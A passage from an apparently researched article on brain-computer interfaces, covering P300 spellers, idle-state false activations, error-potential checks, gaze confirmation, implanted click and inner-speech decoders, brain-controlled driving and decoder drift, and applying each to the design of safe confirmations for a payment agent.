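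The formula also wrongly treats every flash as independent evidence. A flash in a neighbouring row or column can catch the user's attention and evoke a P300 for the wrong item. When the attended character flashes twice within half a second, the brain may hardly respond to the second flash. Designers have tried to prevent both problems with other flashing patterns, including a "checkerboard" that never flashes neighbours together. However, Chandravadia and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the three patterns they compared.

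The four probabilities always add up to 100% because the formula assumes that the user is attending to one of the names. If the user is looking out of the window, the totals still drift apart by chance. After ten rounds of pure noise, totals of 3.5, 0.2, −1.1 and −2.6 would not be unusual, and the formula would give the first name a probability of 95%.

### When the user is not choosing anything

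A synchronous speller assumes that the user is always trying to select something. It therefore makes a selection at the end of every trial, whether or not the user is paying attention (Ma, Kang and colleagues, 2023, *BCI-Utility Metric for Asynchronous P300 Brain-Computer Interface Systems*). If one of the 36 cells read "Send" and noise made every cell equally likely to be selected, an idle user would select "Send" once in 36 trials on average, or once every nine minutes at 15 seconds per trial.

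An asynchronous speller can also select nothing. Zhang, Guan and Wang (2008), in *Asynchronous P300-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces*, present what they describe as the first attempt at this with the P300. Besides modelling the scores of attended and unattended flashes, they recorded people who were not using the interface and modelled their scores too. The program then calculates:

probability that the user is choosing = *cA* / [*cA* + (1 − *c*)*B*]

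*A* is the likelihood of the scores if the user is attending to a particular item, averaged over the items, and *B* is their likelihood if the user is attending to none. The prior *c* is the probability, before taking the scores into account, that the user is choosing something.

If *c* is 50% and an idle user's scores look like those of unattended flashes, this formula gives a probability of about 6% that the user is choosing anything in the noise above. The first name leads the others, but its total after ten rounds is only 3.5, and an attended name should have a total near 10. For the real choice in the table, the probability that the user is choosing is 81% after round 4. This lowers the landlord's probability to 78%, from the 96% found by comparing only the names, so the interface would need more rounds to pass its threshold.

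Zhang and colleagues set *c* to 50%, but note that the right value depends on the application, since people who are typing spend more of their time choosing than people watching television. Someone with a payment agent running in the background is rarely choosing a payee. If *c* were 1%, the probability that the user was choosing would be only 4% after four rounds of the landlord example.

In online tests with four people, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.71 false activations per minute of idle time, or about 43 an hour. Nagel and Spüler (2019), in *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection*, report a much lower rate of 0.075 per minute. Each key in their speller flickers in its own random pattern, and the decoder works out which pattern the visual response in the EEG follows, rather than detecting a P300. The ten participants spent four minutes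 each in the idle state and made three false selections in total. With only 40 minutes of data, the result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from one to 13 an hour, if false selections occur at random.

The idle conditions were also fairly easy. Participants looked below or to the left of the screen, closed their eyes, or sat in front of a covered screen. None looked at the keys while thinking of something else, as a person might when reading a list of payees.

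The low rate also depended on a cautious threshold. Nagel and Spüler calculated that tuning the threshold for typing speed would shorten the average selection from 2.61 seconds to 1.93, but would raise false activations in the idle state to 14.4 per minute, nearly 200 times as many.

Researchers have measured idle detection in other ways, which makes comparison difficult. *Asynchronous Control of P300-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces Using Sample Entropy* distinguishes attentive from inattentive users by how irregular their EEG is. It reached an average accuracy of 94.4%, but only with 15 rounds of flashes. Ma and colleagues analysed recordings from one person who wanted to make 107 selections and to skip ten trials. The algorithm made a selection in 94 of the 107 trials, picking the right item in 75 and the wrong one in 19. It also made a selection in two of the ten trials the person wanted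 to skip, so 21 of its 96 selections (22%) were not what the person wanted.

A payment interface can reduce the danger by flashing its options only while a payment is waiting. If the user ignores a prompt that stays up for 15 seconds, a rate of 0.71 false activations per minute gives a 16% chance of at least one, and a rate of 0.075 gives about 2%. Not all of these would select "Send", but even a 2% chance per ignored prompt is high for an agent that prompts the user several times a day.

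### Adding an error check to the speller

When the speller picks the wrong item, the user may produce an ErrP on seeing it. *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* describes what Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi believed to be the first online test of a P300 speller that checks for ErrPs. Their speller flashed the grid for five rounds, waited a second, then displayed the chosen letter in a large rectangle in front of the grid. If a second decoder found an ErrP, the speller cancelled the letter. Otherwise it added the letter to the text, and the user had to select a backspace to remove a mistake.

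The researchers used five rounds, fewer than usual, because they wanted plenty of misspelled letters. They cut the number to four for participant B1, who was getting 90% of letters right with five. Only B1 and B3 used the live correction. The third participant, B2, had trouble concentrating, probably because of a fault in the screen's brightness.

| | B1 | B3 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters the speller got right | 74 of 109 (68%) | 137 of 202 (68%) |
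| Wrong letters caught | 23 of 35 (66%) | 38 of 65 (58%) |
| Right letters cancelled | 23 of 74 (31%) | 46 of 137 (34%) |
| Right minus wrong letters, without the check* | 39 | 72 |
| Right minus wrong letters, with the check* | 39 | 64 |

*Calculated from the reported counts.

The last two rows measure progress. To delete a wrong letter, the user must select backspace, which is as hard to select as any letter. Ma and colleagues show that the average time per correct letter is therefore *T*/(2*p* − 1), where *T* is the time per selection and *p* is the share of selections that are right. Progress is the number of right letters minus the number of wrong ones, so a user whose speller is right half the time or less never finishes. A letter that the check cancels counts as neither right nor wrong, because it wastes one selection but leaves nothing to delete.

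The check therefore helps only if it cancels more wrong letters than right ones. For B1 the two numbers were equal, and for B3 the check did more harm than good. Dal Seno and colleagues calculated gains of 1.0011 for B1 and 0.8733 for B3, where 1 means the check makes no difference. The counts in the table give 1.00 (39/39) for B1 and 0.89 (64/72) for B3.

A better speller would have made the check look worse. If B1's speller had been right 90% of the time, the same error decoder would have caught about 7 wrong letters in every 100 and cancelled 28 right ones, and progress would have fallen from 80 letters to 59. For this participant, an extra round of flashes was a far better investment. Going from four rounds to five takes a quarter more flashing time, and the difference between 68% and 90% accuracy raises progress from 36 letters per 100 selections to 80. (The 90% comes from a session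 in which B1 copied given letters, so the comparison is rough.)

The error decoder had only one response per letter to use, because the speller displayed the chosen letter once, while the P300 decoder could combine the responses to as many as 60 flashes. The error decoder also had fewer examples to learn from, since only a fifth of the displays in training were wrong. B1's learned from 84 error responses. Dal Seno and colleagues suggest treating every backspace as a label for the response that came before it, so that the decoder could keep learning during ordinary use. They also suggest tuning the decoder for each user to maximise the gain, which they had not done.

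For payments, a needless stop does far less harm than a wrong transfer, so one needless stop for each error caught would be a good trade-off. However, B1's check missed 12 of the 35 errors, far too many for it to be the only safeguard.

*On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* later tested the error response in a speller controlled by motor imagery. Ten people, one of them an intended user of such devices, imagined moving their hands or feet to push a cursor left or right towards a letter. Without their knowledge, the computer was replaying old recordings and moved the cursor the wrong way about 20% of the time. The decoder classified 74% of the responses correctly when participants could see a bar showing the interface's current reading of their brain signals and 78% when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

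A program that never reported an error would have scored about 80%, so the area under the curve is more informative. It was 0.71 with the bar and 0.72 without it, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The researchers analysed the responses after the sessions and did not correct any letters live, so the experiment does not show whether the check would have saved time. They concluded that a speller would still need a backspace.

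The feedback bar showed people that the cursor was about to go the wrong way, which should have removed much of the surprise, yet the ErrP still appeared. The researchers take this as evidence that the ErrP mainly reflects a mismatch between what the user intended and what the interface did.

### Relevance, surprise and wanting

According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers widely accept that the P300 is larger when an event is more relevant and less probable. Wanting an item can make it relevant, but so can suspicion, fear or an instruction to count flashes. In most of the experiments, people didn't want the letters they selected, because the experimenter had told them what to spell.

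The speller can treat the wave as a choice because its designers control the wave's other causes. All rows and columns flash equally often, so none is rarer than the rest. They also flash in random order, so any large responses to a distraction such as a ringing phone will follow different flashes and average out over the rounds.

This protection fails when one of the items stands out. Suppose a fraudster has added an unfamiliar payee to the user's list. The strange name may attract attention each time it flashes, so more rounds would raise the interface's estimated probability that the user wants to pay it. The surprise might wear off after a few flashes, but the name would still matter to a worried user.

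The type of picture shown can also change the brain's response to a machine's right or wrong guess. Berkmush-Antipova, Syrov and colleagues (2024), in *Yes or no?*, asked 23 people to imagine a picture they had just seen. A computer then showed them a picture that they believed was its guess, and they silently agreed or disagreed. The researchers had fixed the guesses in advance, with 24 right and 18 wrong in each run. A negative peak at about 300 milliseconds distinguished "no" from "yes" when the pictures showed objects, animals or faces, but not when they showed numbers. The most consistent difference was a positive peak at about 400 milliseconds.

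The responses to wrong guesses also overlapped noticeably with the responses to pictures that people had only been asked to memorise. Part of what looks like a "no" may therefore be an ordinary response to a new picture. A payment preview consists mostly of names and numbers, so a decoder trained on reactions to pictures might not work on it.

In one driving experiment, the P300 had almost the opposite role from the one it has in a speller. For *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 20 people in a virtual-reality simulator as they followed a car that braked without warning. The braking evoked a P300, which was larger when participants had to brake themselves than when an AI system controlled their speed.

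Zhuang and colleagues then trained a network to predict from the view of the road whether a scene would evoke a strong response, and it was right 82% of the time. They used its prediction as a penalty while training a self-driving program, so the program learned to avoid situations likely to evoke a P300. In the braking test, the program's average driving score was 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for the same learning method without the penalty and 66 for a version trained on people's comparisons of video clips. The scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 19 to 39, so the lead over the video-clip version is uncertain.

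In the speller, a P300 makes the machine more likely to choose an item, and in the car it makes the program avoid a situation. The wave does not indicate whether the person wants something chosen or avoided. The driving experiment also does not show that the wave signals danger in particular, because the experiment included no welcome surprises, such as a traffic jam suddenly clearing. The penalty worked because the important surprises in that simulator were nearly all hazards.

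The two uses could conflict in a payment interface that flashes "Pay landlord 20,000 euros" among other options. A user who notices the extra zero will attend closely to that item, and a decoder built for selection will treat the response as a choice to pay. A safer design would display the payment without flashing it, then flash "Send" and "Do not send" equally often. Refusing would take the same deliberate attention as agreeing, and alarm at the amount would no longer count towards "Send".

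## Confirming a gaze selection with the brain's anticipation signal

An eye tracker lets a person select "Send" without flashing. A camera follows the eyes, and the interface treats a long enough look at a button as a click. Paralysed people already type and browse the web this way, and mixed-reality headsets, which overlay digital objects on the user's surroundings, increasingly rely on gaze too. But people also look at things they only want to read, or rest their eyes somewhere while they think. Designers can reduce accidental clicks by requiring a longer look, but Shishkin and colleagues note that a threshold of a second or more makes control slow and tiresome.

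The proposed remedy is to treat a look as a click only if a decoder detects the user's anticipation signal. When someone looks at "Send" to press it, the signal builds up while they wait for the button to react. Someone who is only reading the label should produce less of the signal or none. The user would not have to do anything extra to confirm the selection.

The idea goes back to at least 1964, when Grey Walter built a "wish switch" that picked up signals from a patient's motor cortex and advanced a slide projector just before the patient pressed the button.

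### A game played with the eyes

In the experiment by Shishkin and colleagues, eight healthy people played a puzzle game in which they moved coloured balls around a board to form lines. To make a move, a player looked at a switch beside the board, then at a ball, then at an empty cell. Looks at the balls had no effect until the player looked at the switch, so players could study the board freely. The researchers also recorded these looks, which gave them a set of long looks that the players had probably not meant as commands. Each person played eight games of up to five minutes, four with a half-second threshold and four with a one-second threshold.

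The researchers ran their decoders on the EEG recordings after the game, so the EEG did not control play. They used 13 electrodes towards the back of the head and only the signal from 200 to 500 milliseconds after each look began. The better of the two decoders combined votes from 15 simple rules, each of which compared one voltage measurement with a threshold. It rejected 90% of the spontaneous looks and accepted 38% of the deliberate looks at the switch, with acceptance ranging from 20% to 47% for individual players. Since players made about eight spontaneous half-second looks per minute, the 10% false-accept rate comes to about 0.8 accidental selections per minute.

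Eye movements could have produced a misleading result, because the eyeball carries an electric charge and each movement shifts the voltage on the scalp. A decoder might learn to recognise how people move their eyes when they select something, which an eye tracker could do without EEG. Shishkin and colleagues therefore ignored the first 200 milliseconds of each look and avoided a type of filter that can smear the jump from an eye movement into later parts of the recording. Electrodes near the eyes picked up very little sideways movement in the stretch they analysed. Planning the next eye movement also produces a negative wave, but that wave is stronger on the side of the head opposite to the planned movement, whereas the wave recorded in the game was stronger on the same side.

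The 38% may be too high. The switch stood to the left or right of the board, while all the spontaneous looks in the comparison were at balls on the board, and the researchers could not rule out that the extreme eye position made the wave larger. Comparing deliberate and spontaneous looks at balls is fairer. When the researchers trained the committee on all three kinds of deliberate look, it accepted 26% of the deliberate looks at balls and 9% of the spontaneous ones. A program that accepted looks at random would have accepted both at the same rate, so the EEG carried some information, though not much.

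### What another half-second of looking achieves

The experiment also provides figures for a much simpler check, requiring a longer look. In 20 minutes of play, the players made an average of 159 spontaneous looks that passed the half-second threshold but only 11 that passed the one-second threshold.

| Rule for accepting a look | Deliberate looks accepted | Accidental selections per minute | Average length of a deliberate look |
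|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second | All | 7.9 | 0.5 s |
| Half a second, plus the EEG check | 38% | 0.8 | 0.5 s |
| One second | All | 0.5 | 1.0 s |
| Half a second with the EEG check, otherwise one second | All | 1.3 | 0.81 s |

*Calculated from the reported averages, assuming that users can hold every deliberate look for long enough and that the decoder accepts the same share of short and long spontaneous looks.*

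The one-second rule allows fewer accidental selections than the EEG check and misses none of the deliberate looks. Shishkin and colleagues favour the combination in the last row over EEG alone, because a user whose look the decoder misses can still select by continuing to look. On these figures, the combination saves about a fifth of a second per selection compared with the one-second rule, but more than doubles the accidental selections. If a better decoder accepted 70% of deliberate looks with no more false accepts, the saving would be about a third of a second. Shishkin and colleagues argue that the main benefit would be fluency, since users would no longer have to guard against resting their eyes in the wrong place. That may matter to someone who uses gaze control all day, but the experiment did not measure fluency.

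The switch beside the board was also a form of confirmation by gaze, and it worked very well. Players reported one to four errors per session, including their own mistakes, in about 270 moves. An EEG check with 0.8 accidental selections per minute would produce about 32 in the same 40 minutes. However, the switch required an extra look for every move.

Without the longer look as a fallback, an EEG check on payments would be tiresome and unsafe. If each attempt had a 38% chance of success, the user would need to look at "Send" 2.6 times on average. If the user glanced at the button four times while checking the amount, for half a second each, a 10% false-accept rate per look would mean a 34% chance that at least one glance sent the money.

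### Intention or feedback?

In *Towards an Eye-Brain-Computer Interface* (2024), Reddy and colleagues combined gaze with the anticipation signal to select targets in extended reality, which includes virtual and mixed reality. A closely related University of Colorado thesis, *Towards an Eye-Brain-Computer Interface for Effortless and Passive Target Selections* (2023), reports that in virtual reality the signal depended more on the user's intention to choose an object than on feedback from the object. This result is encouraging for using the signal to check intent.

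Chiossi and colleagues tested the same question with 28 people in a mixed-reality headset. Before each trial, the participant was told whether to select an icon or only observe it, and whether a brief pop-up would follow. In both cases the participant had to look at the icon for 750 milliseconds, as in the study by Reddy and colleagues. Only selecting the icon then had a real effect, such as opening a web browser.

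Decoders trained on each person's own recordings distinguished the two kinds of look with an average accuracy of 78%, where guessing would give 50%. For people whose data the decoder had not seen, the best accuracy was 69%. Chiossi and colleagues also analysed the recordings afterwards and name a real-time test as the next step.

The regression results give weaker support to the idea that the wave reflects intention. When participants expected a pop-up, the wave was about 1 microvolt more negative for selecting than for observing. When they expected no pop-up, the difference was only 0.06 microvolts, even though selecting an icon still opened something. Intention and feedback together explained just 0.13% of the variation in the wave's size across trials and electrodes. The size of the wave in a single look is therefore almost no help in telling what the user meant, and the decoders must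 have relied mostly on other features of the signal.

Some of those features may be unrelated to intention. Each participant completed twelve blocks of trials, one for each combination of instruction, feedback and setting. EEG drifts over a session, so a decoder trained and tested on trials from the same blocks could partly learn to recognise the block. The 69% result avoids this problem because the decoder was tested on participants it had not been trained on. But Chiossi and colleagues set aside only 10% of participants, about three people, so the accuracy for a larger group could be quite different.

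### A check before the machine acts

The anticipation signal comes during the look, so the interface can decide whether to accept the click before anything happens, whereas an error response can only follow an outcome or a preview. Chiossi and colleagues estimate that processing the signal adds less than 5 milliseconds to the 750-millisecond look.

The signal also comes too early to reflect anything the user sees later. Suppose the user looks at "Pay landlord" and the agent then fills in 20,000 euros instead of 2,000. The anticipation signal came before the wrong amount appeared, so it can only help show that the user meant to press the button. An ErrP after the preview might reveal the mistake. A system could therefore use the anticipation signal to decide whether to open the preview, then check for an ErrP as a sign that the user objects to it. As a first step towards this, Chiossi and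 colleagues suggest giving people feedback unrelated to their actions on some trials and looking for an error response.

Showing the full payment before the user looks at "Send" would partly solve the problem, as long as the user reads it. Even then, the signal would show only that the user expected the button to respond.

### Waiting without wanting

People also anticipate things they do not want. Chiossi and colleagues cite Tanovic and Joormann, who found a stronger anticipation signal when people faced a 50% chance of an electric shock than when the shock was certain or when they were safe. A banking app that counts down to an automatic payment could create a similar state, in which the user watches the countdown and expects the payment but hopes to cancel it in time.

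Chiossi and colleagues want to use the signal to measure uncertainty. In their proposed interface, a confident user's selection would take effect at once but could be undone for a short time, while an uncertain user would have to press a controller or look longer. They associate a larger wave with uncertainty, but in the gaze-controlled game a larger wave marked a deliberate selection. An interface based on the game would therefore accept a look with a large wave, whereas theirs would ask the user to confirm it.

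A live check might also change the signal it measures. In the game, every look that lasted long enough got a response once the switch was on, so players had good reason to expect one. If the interface ignored most of their deliberate looks, they might stop expecting a response and the wave might shrink, or it might grow if uncertainty strengthens it. Recordings from an interface that always responded cannot show whether either would happen.

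Routine could have a similar effect. In the game, the wave was strongest for the look at the switch, weaker for the ball and weakest for the empty cell, where it did not differ significantly from the wave in spontaneous looks. Shishkin and colleagues suggest that the response to the later looks may have been less informative, but they could not separate this from other causes, such as leftover activity from the previous look. They conclude that the method may suit single clicks or the first click in a sequence. It may therefore be less suited to confirming a bank transfer, where "Send" usually comes last, after the payee and the amount.

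Nobody in these experiments used such an interface for months, and predictions for long-term use differ. Shishkin and colleagues think practice might make the wave larger and more stable, and the Colorado thesis suggests that it might begin sooner once people know where the targets are. On the uncertainty account, the wave should weaken as the outcome becomes predictable, as it would for someone who has paid the same rent on the same screen for two years.

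### Buttons, pinches and spoken answers

A person who can use their hands can confirm a gaze selection by pressing a button or pinching two fingers together. Either action signals when the user means to select something, and the user can withhold it. Chiossi and colleagues note that hand gestures become tiring over long sessions and that blinking to confirm can be uncomfortable. These problems are reasons to look for an easier method when an interface requires hundreds of selections a day, but they hardly apply to one rent payment a month.

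Some researchers have used a deliberate mental command instead of a hand movement to confirm a gaze selection. In *NeuroGaze* (2025), participants in virtual reality selected cubes by aiming a controller and pulling the trigger, by looking and pinching, or by looking and giving a mental "pull" command, which software recognised live from a commercial EEG headset. The mental command leaves the hands free, but decoding it adds more delay than the other two methods do. In *GIMIS* (2020), Hou, Bækgaard and colleagues combined gaze with motor imagery and found selection slower than with a long look alone. They suggest the combination as a gradual introduction to brain interfaces for people who are losing control of their eyes, for example in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis. Unlike the anticipation signal, a mental command is deliberate,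 so it is better evidence of agreement but takes effort every time.

A spoken "yes" takes about as long as a slow look, and the user can also repeat the content of the command. If the user says "yes, 2,000 euros to my landlord", the agent can compare the amount and payee with the payment it has prepared. None of the EEG decoders in these experiments could provide these details, since they sort looks into only two kinds.

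Someone who can neither speak nor use their hands could confirm the payment with a second look. After showing the payee and amount, the interface could place "Send" and "Do not send" in new positions, away from the text, and require a one-second look at one of them. An accidental payment would then require two mistaken looks in the right order. The anticipation signal could still speed up the first look, because that look only opens the preview, which the user can quickly close if it opened by mistake.

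## Unintended activations in implanted interfaces

Implanted electrodes give a clearer signal than EEG and need no cap, so it is practical to leave the interface on all day. But the user spends most of the day in the idle state, perhaps eating, watching television or thinking about something else. A decoder that is accurate in tests can still misfire often at home, because tests consist mostly of moments when the user is trying to give a command.

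Suppose a detector checks the signal once a second and wrongly reports a command in 0.1% of idle seconds. In a test with 200 idle seconds, it would have an 82% chance of making no mistakes. At home it would activate falsely about 3.6 times an hour, or 58 times in a 16-hour day. If it checked ten times a second with the same error rate per check, and each error triggered a command, it would activate falsely 36 times an hour. For an interface worn all day, false activations per hour of wear are therefore a more useful measure than accuracy per trial.

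### Clicking by trying to close a hand

The simplest implanted interfaces give their users one command, a click. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling*, Candrea, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested one with a man whose ALS had left him too weak to hold a cup in one hand. Surgeons had placed two 64-electrode grids on the surface of his brain, mainly over areas that control the arm, hand and face. He clicked by briefly trying to close his right hand. The screen highlighted the rows of a keyboard in turn, and he clicked once to select a row and again to select a key in it.

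The decoder labelled the signal "grasp" or "rest" every 100 milliseconds. At first, the interface produced a click only when the last seven labels were all "grasp". The man later said he would prefer a more sensitive detector, even if it made more false clicks, so the researchers lowered the requirement to any four of the seven. After each click, the interface ignored the signal for one second so that one grasp could not produce two clicks.

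| Median across sessions | Seven votes of seven | Four votes of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted grasps detected | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| False clicks per minute | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| False clicks per hour | 1.74 | 6.03 |
| Delay from start of grasp to click on screen | 0.93 s | 0.68 s |
| Correct characters per minute | 9.1 | 10.2 |

The stricter rule missed more grasps and made fewer false clicks, as expected, but with only nine sessions under each rule, neither difference was statistically significant. The differences in delay and typing speed were significant. The stricter rule's median of 1.74 false clicks an hour understates its average rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 14.4, so a few sessions must have been much worse than the rest.

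Requiring several votes prevents fewer false clicks than it would if the votes were independent. If each vote during idle periods had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, four or more wrong votes out of seven would be about 250,000 times as likely as seven out of seven. In practice, requiring only four votes produced about 3.5 times as many false clicks as requiring all seven. The votes are far from independent because the decoder bases each one on the last second of recordings, so neighbouring votes share most of their data. Brain activity that resembles a grasp can also last long enough to produce seven wrong votes in a row.

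### From the laboratory to the home

These false-click rates come from laboratory spelling sessions, where the man sat with his forearms on armrests and clicked about 11 times a minute. The one-second pauses alone ruled out false clicks for about 11 seconds of every minute. Any click within 1.5 seconds of the start of a grasp also counted as correct, even if something else had caused it. At home he might walk around, talk or move his hands, and the sessions don't show how often the detector would register these activities as a grasp. If the rate of 6.03 an hour held for a 16-hour day, he would make about 96 false clicks.

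Candrea and colleagues also describe an earlier implant that a woman with ALS used at home for more than three years. Her interface detected clicks from one pair of electrodes, and researchers needed several months of data to tune the settings that suppressed unintended clicks. Its accuracy was 87% to 91%, but this figure combines clicks correctly detected and correctly withheld, so it can't be converted into false activations per hour.

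The harm from a false click depends on what it selects. In the speller, a single false click only selects a row. A payment screen could similarly require two clicks on "Send" within ten seconds. If six false clicks an hour came at random moments, two would fall that close together about once every ten hours. Such pairs would be more common if false clicks came in bursts, so moving the button between clicks would be safer, as in the two-look check for gaze control.

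### Words the user did not mean to say

Speech interfaces give users far more commands than a click does. Users normally try to speak aloud, even if no intelligible sound comes out, and the system decodes the words from activity in the motor cortex. Trying to speak tires people with paralysis, so researchers have also tried to decode inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied four people with ALS or a stroke who had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three of them silently said sentences shown on a screen while the interface decoded them live. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, was 14% to 33%. For the two people who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the rate was 26% to 54%.

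The brain activity for a silent word was similar to that for trying to say the same word, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech performed better than chance on recordings of silent sentences. An interface built for attempted speech could therefore also pick up words its user meant to keep private.

The researchers then looked for inner speech they hadn't asked for. Two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen, with no instructions on how to count. A decoder restricted to number words produced higher numbers as the count went on, which suggests it was picking up silent counting. In another test, the same two people followed prompts such as thinking of song lyrics or clearing their minds. Prompts for verbal thoughts led to an average of 22.3 decoded words per trial for one person and 9.3 for the other. When they tried to clear their minds, the decoder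 still produced an average of 5.8 and 4.6 words.

Most of this output was gibberish, and Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. That is fairly reassuring for privacy but less so for control, because an interface that acts on decoded words can act on words its user never thought.

Silent reading and listening also produced recognisable word patterns in the motor cortex. If the agent displays "Send 2,000 euros to your landlord?", the user may read it silently before deciding, and an inner-speech interface might treat the decoded words as an instruction to send the money.

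### Ignoring inner speech, or locking it out

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first is for interfaces controlled by attempted speech, and relies on a difference in overall brain activity between trying to say a word and saying it silently. They trained a decoder on attempted and silent sentences, labelling the attempted ones with their sounds and the silent ones as silence. On recordings it had not been trained on, the decoder kept most of its accuracy for attempted speech and produced very little output for silent speech.

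This decoder has not yet been tested live. The silent sentences in the test came from the same 50-word vocabulary as the training sentences, and participants said them on cue. The result therefore does not show how well the decoder would ignore counting, daydreaming or a remembered conversation.

The second safeguard is for interfaces controlled by inner speech itself. The interface suppresses all output until it detects an imagined keyword, "chittychittybangbang", which the researchers chose because it has a complex sound and rarely comes up otherwise. One participant silently said 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without. In 79 of the 80 trials, the interface correctly produced output after the keyword and none without it.

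This is a good result for a first live test, but it came from one person in one session. Only 40 trials tested whether the interface would stay locked without the keyword. Even if it stayed locked in all 40, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as about 7% per sentence. If the rate were 1%, a user who silently said 300 sentences in an hour of thinking and reading would unlock the interface by mistake three times on average.

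The keyword also came up far more often in the test than it would at home. The language model, which helps the decoder choose between possible words, gave equal probability to sentences with and without the keyword. A model set for home use would give the keyword a lower probability, which should reduce false unlocking but would also make the interface miss more genuine uses of the keyword. No trial tested what happens when the user hears or reads the keyword without wanting to unlock anything.

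An interface can also detect the keyword correctly and then get the next words wrong. In the keyword trials, the word error rate after unlocking was 43.45%, even with the 50-word vocabulary. A payment would therefore need a preview even after a genuine keyword.

### Driving a car with brain signals

A misread command can do more harm in a car than in a typing program. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a man in California, paralysed in all four limbs, remotely drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Michigan. The team, from Caltech, Ford and the electrode maker Blackrock Neurotech, recorded signals from two implanted electrode arrays. The man controlled a cursor on his screen by imagining that he was moving his right thumb. The cursor's horizontal position set the steering and its vertical position set the speed.

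The brain signals controlled nothing else in the real car. The man could slow it to a stop by moving the cursor down. A separate brake, which he operated by imagining a click with his left index finger, was available only in a driving simulator.

Three evaluators scored each drive from video. A complete route with no faults scored 1. They multiplied the score by 0.8 for each collision and by 0.9 for each lane deviation or missed stop sign. A "collision" included any moment when the car was about to hit something and the safety driver had to take over. On four routes through a mock town, where the man ignored traffic lights and stop signs, the average score was 0.78, slightly below the 0.8 for a drive with one collision and no other faults. In 36 runs on an obstacle course, the average was 0.94, above the 0.9 for a run with one lane deviation and no other faults.

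These scores do not separate decoding errors from the driver's mistakes or the effects of delay. In video from the mock town, the car responded an average of 1.3 seconds after the man's command. In that time, it would travel about 2.4 metres at its top speed of 4 miles per hour, or about 18 metres at 30 miles per hour.

Zou and colleagues tested the click separately. In one task, the man had to click as soon as a circle appeared, except on trials marked by a low tone. The false-click rate, which included clicks that came too early or too late, was 26.7% when he used his right index finger, compared with 12.5% for 20 people without paralysis who used a mouse. In a simulated braking task, where he clicked when an obstacle appeared in front of the car, his rate was 1.7% with the same finger and 0.3% with the left index finger. The false-click rate in one task is therefore a poor predictor of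 the rate in another, and neither task resembled hours with the interface on but not in use.

A false click was also fairly safe in the simulator because it stopped the car for a second. Stopping could still be dangerous in fast traffic, but when designers have a choice, they should use an error-prone signal to trigger the action that does the least harm.

Several safeguards in the real drives did not depend on brain signals. The team used closed courses without traffic or pedestrians, and software limited the car to 4 miles per hour. Operators at the car had to switch on remote control before the man could drive. A safety driver sat inside and could press the brake pedal or end remote control with the parking brake. The experiment shows that a person can steer a car with brain signals under close supervision, but it gives little evidence that the signals would be safe without that supervision.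 Similar safeguards for a payment agent would be a low spending limit, a list of approved payees and a person who can stop a transfer.

During training and testing, the decoder sometimes pulled the cursor strongly to one side, up or down when the driver did not intend it. As a safety check, he reported these pulls to the researchers, who corrected the decoder. In a moving car, such a pull could turn the wheel or change the speed.

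### How the signal drifts

Drift comes partly from the electrodes and partly from changes in the activity of individual neurons, and it often causes a persistent pull on the cursor. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues measured drift in 73 sessions with one man over five years. He moved a cursor by trying to move his hand as if it held a joystick.

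Researchers have distinguished two kinds of change in neural activity. In a baseline shift, a neuron's average activity rises or falls, but it still responds most to the same direction of movement. The decoder treats the shift as a command, so the cursor drifts. In a tuning change, the neuron starts to respond to a different direction, or its response becomes stronger or weaker. The decoder then decodes the user's real commands incorrectly.

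After one or two weeks without correction, the typical unwanted push on the cursor was about 79% as strong as the user's own push when the cursor was far from a target. Wilson and colleagues consider this enough to make control almost impossible. Software can correct a baseline shift by updating the averages it subtracts from the signal. Tuning changes are harder to correct because the decoder has to relearn what the signals mean.

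Electrodes on the surface of the brain tend to give a more stable signal, since each one combines the activity of many thousands of neurons. The click detector that Candrea and colleagues tested worked without an update for 111 days after its last training session. On day 118, it began to miss many more grasps. The researchers found no fault in the equipment and no change in the man's strength or health that could explain the decline.

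Decoding accuracy in the driving study stayed similar across three years of recordings, but the researchers trained a new decoder at the start of every session. The study therefore did not test whether one fixed decoder would stay accurate that long.

### What recalibration does to an old threshold

Drift is a particular problem for a detector with a fixed threshold. The detector from the start of this section makes 3.6 false activations an hour. Suppose its idle scores average 0 and its scores for real commands average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 then produces the 0.1% error rate. The table shows the effect of a baseline shift that raises or lowers every score by the same amount while the threshold stays fixed.

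| Shift in all scores | False activations per hour | Real commands detected |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.08 | 82% |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 92% |
| None | 3.6 | 97% |
| +0.5 | 17 | 99% |
| +1 | 66 | 99.8% |

*Calculated for normally distributed scores and one decision per second.*

A downward shift is easy to notice because the user has to repeat commands. After an upward shift, the interface responds better to intended commands, but false activations become more frequent while the user is idle. A short test in which the user only gives commands would miss this problem.

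Recalibration can correct the drift, but it also changes the scores that the threshold applies to. When Candrea and colleagues retrained their click detector about four months after its performance dropped, the best rule required six votes out of seven rather than four. With that rule, the detector caught 94.8% of grasps and produced about 12 false clicks an hour.

They also simulated updating the original decoder with data from each earlier spelling session while keeping the four-vote rule. The hit rate rose from 97.3% to 99.1%, but false clicks rose from 9.42 to 38.46 an hour. A user might welcome the update because fewer clicks failed, without realising that unintended selections had become about four times as frequent. Designers therefore need to retest the threshold on idle recordings after an update, since a statistical guarantee for the old threshold would not automatically apply to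 the new decoder.

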